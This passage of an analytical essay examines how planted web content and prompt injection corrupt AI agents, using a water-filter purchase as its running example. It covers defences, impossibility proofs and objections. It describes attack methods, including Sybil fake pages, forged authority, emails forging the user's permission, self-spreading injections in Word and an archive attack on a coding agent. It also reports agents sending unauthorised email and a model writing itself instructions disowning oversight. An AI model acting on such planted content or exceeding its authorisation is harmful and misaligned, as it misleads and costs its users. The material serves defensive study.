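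A curated index protects the agent from tampering after a page is reviewed, but it also misses genuine corrections until a reviewer updates the copy. A list of approved domains, by contrast, lets in every later change to those sites. If an owner lets the registration lapse, a stranger can buy the domain while it is still on the list.

Approving a site also doesn't vet the people who write on it. On the marketplace, sellers write the listings and customers write the reviews. In their scan, Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions in listings and user posts. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov examined attacks through user-written content that agents often retrieve. A developer can exclude reviews, but they may be the only place where a customer reports that the filter leaks.

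### Corroboration as a procedure

If the agent reads the open web, it can compare sources before it acts.

1. The agent extracts the claim in a form specific enough to test, such as "filter A fits the RX-200". A page about the next refrigerator in the range then doesn't count as support.
2. It finds out where each page got the claim. The refrigerator maker knows from its own design, the filter's manufacturer from its tests, and a customer from having fitted one. A shop that copied the maker's table adds no new evidence. Identical wording, a common owner or a trail of citations back to one page all suggest a shared origin.
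3. It compares the answers from the separate origins, including any that contradict the claim.
4. It acts only if enough of them agree. If they conflict, or if it has found only one origin, it abstains and tells the user why.

Step 2 is difficult because the web seldom records where a claim came from, and software often can't match a reworded copy to its original. A claim that appears on many sites may also have few separate origins. For example, twenty shops may list a filter, but perhaps only its manufacturer has tested the fit.

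Requiring the agent to abstain when sources conflict would have helped GPT-5 in Shah and Ozgur's test, where the model sometimes read truthful articles and still gave the false figure. Under that rule, it would have reported the disagreement. But an attacker could exploit the rule. A competitor who can't persuade the agent to buy the wrong filter could publish one false warning about the right one, and an agent that applied the rule strictly would then buy neither.

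### When fake sources outnumber real ones

A less strict agent can take a vote. Let *s* be the number of sound, independent sources that answer the question correctly, *e* the number of honest sources that all give the same wrong answer, and *k* the number of corrupted sources that support it. The right answer wins if

*s* > *e* + *k*.

With no honest mistakes, this reduces to *s* > *k*, so more than *k* sound independent sources will outvote *k* corrupted ones. For example, four correct reports from customers who have fitted the filter will outvote three fake reports.

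The attacker can add more reports. The number of reliable sources doesn't grow in response, because it depends on how many people know the answer and have published it. Five fake reports on five new websites would outvote the four customers. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many. Domain names often cost about $10 a year, and a language model can write the pages in minutes.

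If an agent requires three agreeing sources, an attacker can create three. To resist this, the agent has to count only sources that are hard to fake, such as sites with a long record or signers with verified identities. Signatures can help even if they don't show that a claim is true, because the agent can count five pages signed by the same person as one source. But an agent that counts only established sources excludes honest new ones, just as an approved list does.

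### A provable limit on one page's influence

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a method for systems that answer questions from passages retrieved by a search. It can guarantee a correct answer as long as the number of corrupted passages stays below a limit. An ordinary system gives the model all the passages together, so one malicious passage can influence how the model uses the others. RobustRAG divides the passages into small groups and has the model answer the question separately from each group, or reply "I don't know". A planted instruction or false claim can then corrupt only the answer from its own group.

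Voting is the simplest way to combine the answers. Suppose an attacker gets one page into a list of ten and pushes out the lowest-ranked page. Of the nine honest pages left, five name filter A, two name filter B, and two give no answer. Filter A leads by three votes and the malicious page can add only one vote to B, so A wins whatever that page contains. In general, the result is certain if the lead among the honest pages is greater than the number of malicious pages.

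Voting works poorly on free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" look like different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards keywords whose count is below a threshold. Repeating a word within a page doesn't raise its count. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. To certify a question, the software checks the answers produced by every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to remain.

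Without an attack, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about recent news, and the ordinary system answered 69%. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct even if the attacker knew the whole defence. The ordinary system had no such guarantee. In tests with actual attacks, which used false passages and planted instructions, RobustRAG reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

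The tests mainly allowed one malicious passage among ten, and they used models that are now several generations old. The guarantee also depends on useful honest passages outnumbering malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues note that without such a majority, even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone. Separating the passages also makes it harder to answer questions that require facts from several pages. One page might explain which version of the refrigerator the user has, and another which filter fits it. Putting passages in larger groups lets the model combine such facts, but leaves fewer separate answers to outvote a corrupted one.

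The proof covers one question and one set of search results. A research agent searches many times and uses earlier answers to choose later queries, so a developer would need to protect the whole sequence of searches and answers.

### Defences for research agents

Zhu and colleagues tested two simpler defences on the research agent DeerFlow, using the false documents they had written with MisKnow-Agent. The first was a prompt that told the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified, support important claims with a primary source or independent, reliable sources, and qualify or omit weak claims. Without a defence, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model, compared with 37% to 57% with the prompt.

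The second defence checked the report after it was written. Another agent running on the same model listed the claims that mattered to the conclusion, searched for evidence on each, and then kept, corrected, qualified or removed the claim. This lowered failure rates to between 20% and 58%, depending on the model. With both defences, the rates ranged from 15% to 62%, so one model improved greatly but another still failed in most cases.

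For the other model, Intern-S1-Pro, the rate fell from 76% to 57% with the prompt and to 58% with the review, but only to 62% with both. With 100 tasks per condition, the gap between 57% and 62% could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the reviewing agent found the planted documents again because it searched the same collection as the first agent. This would also happen on the real web, since the false page would still be online when the reviewer searched.

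The tests counted only false conclusions, so they don't show whether the defences also removed true ones.

### Defences for search agents

Chen and colleagues gave three models a defensive prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers. The prompt ranked types of evidence in five tiers and told the agent to check that domains were genuine, require two or three independent sources, and treat all web content as potentially hostile. In a separate condition, the researchers ran the models in the default setup of OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, with a few changes needed for the test. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

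| Model | Attacks | No defence | Defensive prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | All six | 31.4 | 24.6 | 34.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Forged authority | 27.3 | 25.0 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | All six | 20.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Forged authority | 22.7 | 18.2 | 11.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | All six | 17.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Forged authority | 25.0 | 4.5 | 15.9 |

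The prompt helped all three models overall. On Gemini, it cut the success rate of hidden false facts from 18.2% to zero and that of false consensus from 72.7% to 54.5%. But it made almost no difference to forged authority or to the chain of sources that cite one another. Requiring two or three sources probably did little against the chain, because the attack supplied three. Ranking evidence by type may even help an attacker who can imitate a respected institution.

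OpenClaw's default setup helped two models but made Gemini much more vulnerable to forged authority, which succeeded in 26 of 44 cases instead of 12. Chen and colleagues did not determine which part of the setup caused this. They also had to tell the agents explicitly to search, because without that instruction Gemini searched in only 29% of cases in OpenClaw and MiniMax in 0.3%. An agent that doesn't search avoids planted pages but can't find current information, such as the price of a filter. Developers should test the model and the surrounding software together, because the same setup can protect one model and make another more vulnerable.

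### What a person can catch

A user asked to approve a purchase can catch a wrong quantity more easily than a wrong part number. Before paying, the filter agent might ask its user to approve one RX-200 filter from the small shop for $38 and add that three sources confirm the fit. The user can't tell from this summary that the three sources share one origin. The model that the false page misled also writes the summary, so it may state the mistake without any sign of doubt.

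A full answer can contain more clues. In SearchGEO, GPT-5.4-mini rated how credible each answer looked from the question and the answer alone. Across the 13 models, answers that recommended the invented product averaged 0.39 out of 1, and the other answers under attack averaged 0.79. However, GPT-5.4-mini may have scored the first group lower because it didn't recognize the product. A person who knows little about filters would have fewer clues, especially with a one-line request.

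People also stop reading requests that they see often. The best field evidence comes from older software. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that Chrome users clicked past about 70% of warnings about a site's certificate, while Firefox users clicked past a third. But users of both browsers ignored at most about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. In a 2012 study of Android phones by Felt and colleagues, only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when they installed it.

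Neither study involved AI agents, so the percentages don't apply directly to them. But the difference between kinds of browser warning suggests that people can respond well to a warning that seems serious. If an agent asks before every click, users will probably learn to approve without reading. A request that appears only before a payment is more likely to get their attention.

When the agent asks the user to approve a purchase, its code can copy the shop, price and quantity directly from the payment request, so that a planted page can't change how they are described. The code can also show where the part number came from. A user who reads "Only the seller's page says that this filter fits" knows what to check, whereas "three sources confirm the fit" encourages them to approve the purchase.

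### The price of checking

A check is worth making if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. If *p* is the chance that the order is wrong, *d* the share of errors that the check catches, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of checking, the condition is

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that 2% of orders are wrong, that ten minutes of careful checking catches 80% of the errors, and that the user values their time at $20 an hour. The check then costs $3.33. For a $40 filter, it prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $40 = $0.64, so it isn't worth the time. For a $1,500 refrigerator, it prevents an average loss of $24, so it clearly is. The check breaks even when a wrong order would cost the user about $208, and even a cheap filter could cost more than that if it leaked and ruined the kitchen floor.

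A ten-second glance at the summary costs about six cents. Even if it catches only one error in ten, it prevents an average loss of eight cents on the $40 filter. So it can make sense for users to glance at the request and approve it, although most errors will get through.

Checking also uses up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save. If the user could have found and ordered the filter in 15 minutes, ten minutes of checking means the agent saves them only five. The user may have to open the same pages the agent read, in which case the agent has saved them little more than typing in the order.

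Automated checks take fewer resources, but they still add computation. When ten passages are each in their own group, the keyword version of RobustRAG calls the model 11 times instead of once, although the first ten calls each read only one passage and can run in parallel. Chen and colleagues point out that attackers need fewer resources than defenders, because an attacker can publish a few coordinated pages once while the defender has to check sources for every question.

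A developer could reduce the cost per user by checking a filter's part number once and storing the result for everyone. One check might then serve thousands of orders, so the developer could afford to call the manufacturer. But if the stored number were wrong, every agent that used it would order the wrong filter.

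## Is integrity failure built into the design?

All of these defences leave some way for a bad page to cause a wrong order. Raghavan and Schneier would expect this. Their essay, also published on Schneier on Security, calls the vulnerability "the feature working correctly" and says that the adversary is inside the agent's loop "by architecture". Those phrases could mean only that some failures will always get through or, more strongly, that no possible design can prevent them. The stronger claim would take much more evidence to establish.

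### The argument step by step

The essay makes its case briefly and partly in slogans. As a series of premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. A useful agent has to read sources that neither its user nor its developer controls.
2. The model processes all text by one mechanism, whoever wrote it.
3. The model's output determines what the agent does.
4. Therefore, anyone who writes a page that the agent reads can influence what it does.

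The premise about sources is hard to deny, since an agent can't learn a small shop's price without reading something the shop wrote. The premise about text describes standard models accurately, but Raghavan and Schneier go too far when they write that no mechanism exists to mark a token's privileges. ASIDE does this by rotating the embeddings of fetched text, though the model still has to learn what the mark means. Whether the premise about output holds depends on the software around the model. In an ordinary agent the model chooses each action, but in CaMeL a page can only supply values to an existing plan and affect which of its branches run.

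The conclusion follows, but it shows only that pages can influence agents, which users want. To show that this influence leads to failure, the argument must also assume that an agent can't always tell a false claim from a true one, or a planted command from legitimate guidance. Raghavan and Schneier support this premise with an analogy to autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks healthy tissue because it resembles an invader. Experiments provide better support. Contestants successfully attacked every model that Dziemian and colleagues tested, and a single false article misled GPT-5 in some runs where it had also read truthful ones.

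With that addition, the premises imply that failure is always possible in an agent whose model reads the open web and chooses its own actions. They don't imply that failure is frequent, which depends on how many bad pages agents retrieve and how often they act on them. They also don't imply that failure is unavoidable, because a developer can build an agent for which one of the premises is false. Even in an ordinary agent, some harms are avoidable. For example, a spending limit prevents a large overpayment, though not a wrong part number.

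The essay is more cautious than its slogans. Raghavan and Schneier write that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs", and that agents and integrity "aren't fundamentally opposed". They want developers to choose an architecture that provides integrity, which assumes that such an architecture is possible.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Two papers from 2026 try to prove that some failures are unavoidable. The simpler proof comes from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Suppose an honest shop and a dishonest shop publish identical pages claiming that a filter fits, and the agent has no other way to check. It receives the same information in both cases, so it must place the order with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore buys the wrong filter from the dishonest shop with probability *p*, and refuses the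 right filter from the honest shop with probability 1 − *p*. Since

*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1,

at least one of these two error rates is 50% or more.

The proof assumes that both situations can occur, that an attacker can bring about the bad one, and that everything available to the agent is identical in both, including its memory and the results of any checks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem doesn't prove that every deployment has such a pair of situations. A check that can tell the two apart, such as a call to the filter's manufacturer, removes the dilemma. They predict, but do not prove, that the ambiguity will become more common as agents gain autonomy.

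The theorem is also compatible with rare failure. If a share *f* of such pages are false, the agent's overall error rate is

*f* *p* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*).

When 1% of the pages are false, an agent that always orders is wrong 1% of the time. The theorem still matters for the filter errand because it covers false evidence as well as planted instructions. No training can teach a model to tell apart two identical pages.

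Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove a limit on the model itself. They define a property called semantic-faithful control. A model has it if its decisions to refuse a request, use a tool or write to memory depend only on what untrusted text means and never on how someone has encoded it. Adding a meaningless string of characters to a page, for example, should not change whether the agent pays. Their theorem applies to models that meet three conditions:

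- trusted instructions and untrusted text pass through the same embeddings and layers
- nothing in the architecture permanently marks which text is which
- the decision to use a tool comes from those same layers.

The proof begins with the difficulty of working out where text came from. Given one of the model's internal representations, and even odds that it came from trusted or untrusted text, the lowest achievable error rate in guessing the source is

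½ × (1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations, which is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. A distance of 0.98 would leave an error rate of 1%. Pant and colleagues then note in the proof that untrusted text affects the calculation that authorises tools, and that training can cover only finitely many of the endless ways to encode the same meaning. They conclude that nothing inside the shared layers can guarantee the property.

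This supports the claim that nobody can guarantee good behaviour, which is weaker than the claim that the model will fail. In any learned system, good behaviour on a finite set of examples never proves good behaviour on every input. The last step of the proof nevertheless concludes that the model must fail. That doesn't follow, because a model may correctly handle an encoding it wasn't trained on. The proof also assumes that trusted and untrusted text overlap inside the model. Measurements on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, are consistent with that assumption but don't establish it.

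The theorem does not apply to designs that process the two kinds of text separately or leave authorisation to outside code. It also does not address false evidence. Semantic-faithful control allows the statement "this filter fits" to affect the order because the statement has a meaning, even if it is false.

### "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two"

Raghavan and Schneier describe a trilemma in which an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart agent can't verify its inputs. A smart and secure agent checks everything, but slowly, because they argue that AI can't do the checking. A fast and secure agent has deliberately limited abilities.

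Much of the evidence on defences fits this description. FIDES completed fewer benchmark tasks than an unprotected agent, Prismata was slower, and Firefox's AI mode can't fill in a form.

But giving up speed doesn't always make an agent more secure, although "pick any two" implies that it does. If the same fraudster wrote all the pages that recommend a filter, an agent that spends an hour reading them is no safer than one that spends a minute. The tradeoff is also a matter of degree, which the trilemma presents as a choice between extremes. SOPGuard, for instance, restored separation between websites with little loss of speed or usefulness, and thousands of agents can reuse a single slow check of a part number.

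The claim that AI can't help with checking is also too strong. Zhu and colleagues' reviewing agent ran on the same model as the research agent it checked, yet it reduced the number of false conclusions, though many remained. The trilemma is a good but unproven rule of thumb about trade-offs.

### The comparison with "trusting trust"

In a 1984 lecture, the Unix pioneer Ken Thompson described how to hide a back door in a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. When his corrupted compiler compiled the login program, it added a way in for the attacker. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it added the code for doing both to the new compiler. A programmer could read all the source code for both programs and find nothing wrong.

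Raghavan and Schneier call the corruption of an agent's state "Ken Thompson's 'trusting trust' attack all over again". Poisoned text in the context leads to poisoned output, which becomes part of later contexts. They write that if the agent summarises the conversation, the summary includes the injection, and if the user clears everything, the agent loses what it has learned.

Some cases fit Thompson's example well. Willison describes an attack on Microsoft Word, found by Håkon Måløy, in which hidden instructions in one document could make the Copilot assistant copy them into the document it was drafting. The new document could then spread the instructions without the original. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, but no mitigation covered the whole class of attack by then. Poisoned training data is an even closer match, because nobody can find the corruption by reading a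 model's parameters, just as nobody could find Thompson's by reading the source code.

An ordinary web page can alter the agent's context and perhaps a saved note, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so a new session without that note starts clean. Users can also read and delete the note if the software shows it to them. Restarting a task such as choosing a water filter takes a few minutes.

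Corruption in an agent's text doesn't always survive. Willison discusses a case reported by OpenAI in which a model in training, while summarising its own work, wrote itself odd instructions, including that it did not answer to corporations or governments. A later summary left them out, and OpenAI saw no difference in the model's behaviour during that run. The case shows that instructions that look planted can drop out of a summary without anyone intervening, but it is weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker would write text meant to survive.

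Tampering is harder to detect in agents than in compilers. David A. Wheeler showed in 2005 that programmers can expose Thompson's trick by compiling the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler and comparing the results. This works because correct compilation can be exactly repeatable. Two uncompromised models will summarise the same page in different words, so a mismatch between their summaries doesn't show that either model has been tampered with.

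### What a security agency and the developers say

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which agrees with much of the essay. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, called language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. He argued that developers can fix the classical kind but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and that there is "a good chance" this will never change. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

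Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) stated that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams. The company was still optimistic that finding attacks early and training against them would reduce the actual risk.

OpenAI's view then moved closer to the problem of false evidence. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through lies and pressure. Detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting what a manipulated agent can do, as David C does. David C points developers to designs such as CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich.

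Anthropic has become more confident. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". By the summer of 2026, Willison reports, Anthropic's Cat Wu said of its coding agent that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". That August, the company made auto mode the default for most of the agent's users. In this mode, software decides whether to allow each action. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents, their admissions of weakness are more persuasive than their reassurances.

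### Objection: reliable systems can have unreliable parts

Raghavan and Schneier write that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations." A reader of Schneier's blog replied that by this reasoning no system that depends on people could be reliable, yet shops and hospitals mostly work. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown rigorously in 1956 how to build a dependable machine from components that sometimes fail.

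Suppose three models each get the part number wrong 10% of the time, independently, and the agent takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. As a general statement, then, the essay's sentence is false.

However, von Neumann's result requires the components to fail independently. Suppose a false page misleads all three models in 2% of errands, and each model errs independently in 8% of the rest. The vote is then wrong in about 3.8% of errands. Adding more models would shrink the contribution from independent errors towards zero, but the 2% would remain. Different models often make the same mistakes, and an attacker can look for pages that fool several of them.

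Combining different kinds of parts makes their failures more independent. A spending limit doesn't read web pages, so false content can't affect it, and a lookup in the refrigerator maker's catalogue fails for different reasons than a model does. Better agents will probably rely on such combinations more than on votes among models.

### Objection: people also act on unverified pages

A person ordering a filter reads the same unvetted pages and sometimes buys the wrong filter. No one expects shoppers to be infallible, so perhaps an agent should only have to do as well as a careful person. OpenAI compares agents to customer service staff, whom callers regularly try to deceive. Their employer accepts that some callers will succeed and caps the refunds staff can give.

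People can also fail to stop dangerous actions. In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked them to approve its actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of such actions. But the study measured how closely people read routine requests, not how well they judge web pages. In Shah and Ozgur's test of conflicting articles, people did far better than the agents.

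The Decoder objects that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. It argues that people can learn to recognise scams, but only the developer can fix a technical flaw in an agent. The contrast is overstated, since developers also train models to resist deception, but a user who never sees the page can't protect the agent from it.

A scam that fools one shopper may fail on the next, who has different experience and habits, but agents that share a model tend to fall for the same scams. An error rate that matches a human's may therefore be acceptable for one errand but dangerous across thousands of agents.

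### Objection: attack rates are falling

Defenses against prompt injection have improved. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to try to extract a secret by email from his personal agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Willison, about 6,000 attempts failed. In a commissioned test of 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. If this progress continues, prompt injection could become a rare fault that engineers manage like any other.

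Some of the protection comes from software around the model. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 in browser tests had a 0% success rate with two extra layers of protection and a 3.7% success rate without them. The 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, too few to rule out a weakness in a few percent of similar ones.

Less than three weeks after Willison wrote about the 720 attempts, he described an attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claimed an 80% success rate. Claude downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran code that loaded the attacker's file in place of one of Python's standard components. Another programmer objected that this wasn't prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the website, and Willison agreed. This distinction makes the case more relevant to data integrity, because the agent did harm by treating a stranger's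 file as genuine.

Attackers can also forge the user's permission. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used one model to write emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for a summary. The emails often included an invented earlier message in which the user let the assistant reply for them. The assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for ordinary emails that claimed permission. The attacker had up to 45 attempts per scenario and knew the assistant's instructions, which encouraged the assistant to act without asking, but 61.4% of first attempts succeeded. Falling success rates for familiar attacks are good evidence about those attacks, but weaker evidence about how agents handle forged context and false claims.

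### Objection: the flaw is in how developers assemble agents

A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?* argued that any software with untrusted data and unlimited access has this problem. On this view, developers could fix agents by assembling them differently, because the language model isn't the cause.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives this objection a formal basis. The paper compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal. A computer-checked proof shows that an agent with a fixed plan meets this standard if, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection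 could call.

If the software withdraws the tools only after the agent has read both a hostile email and a secret, an injected call can leak the secret before the tools are withdrawn. The proof also assumes that each injection can trigger only one call, that the moment when the model follows an injection doesn't depend on the user's secrets or on whether the software blocked an earlier call, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. Under these conditions, the guarantee holds no matter how susceptible the model is to injections.

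This is a strong argument against the view that language models make every agent insecure. It is also close to the recommendation of Raghavan and Schneier, who blame today's architecture and ask for a different one. But Dongol considers only leaks of the user's data, and leaves out agents whose model chooses every step. An agent could buy the wrong filter without leaking anything. Withdrawing the payment tool would prevent the purchase altogether, and Dongol notes that software that blocks every action trivially passes his test. Assembling an agent better can therefore protect its choice of actions, but not the accuracy of its facts.

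### Objection: there has been little damage

Scans of the web have found mostly crude or harmless injections, and Zscaler did not confirm that any real agent had paid the scammer behind the fake Python documentation. This counts against any claim that serious failures are already common, as one might expect them to be if integrity failure were built into agents.

The comparison with SQL injection is less useful for predicting the future of prompt injection. David C recalls that SQL injection became known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. He fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their software. There is some hope in what followed, since a decade of breaches led to better defaults and SQL injection is now rare on websites. But prompt injection so far lacks a complete technical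 fix like the one developers could adopt for SQL injection.

Willison has predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, comparing it to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In August he still presented this as a prediction and wrote that he would like to be proved wrong by the end of the year. Until then, a lack of reported incidents is hard to interpret, because agents that share a weakness can go a long time without an incident and then fail together. A user whose filter doesn't fit may also blame the shop or their own typing and never suspect the page their agent read.
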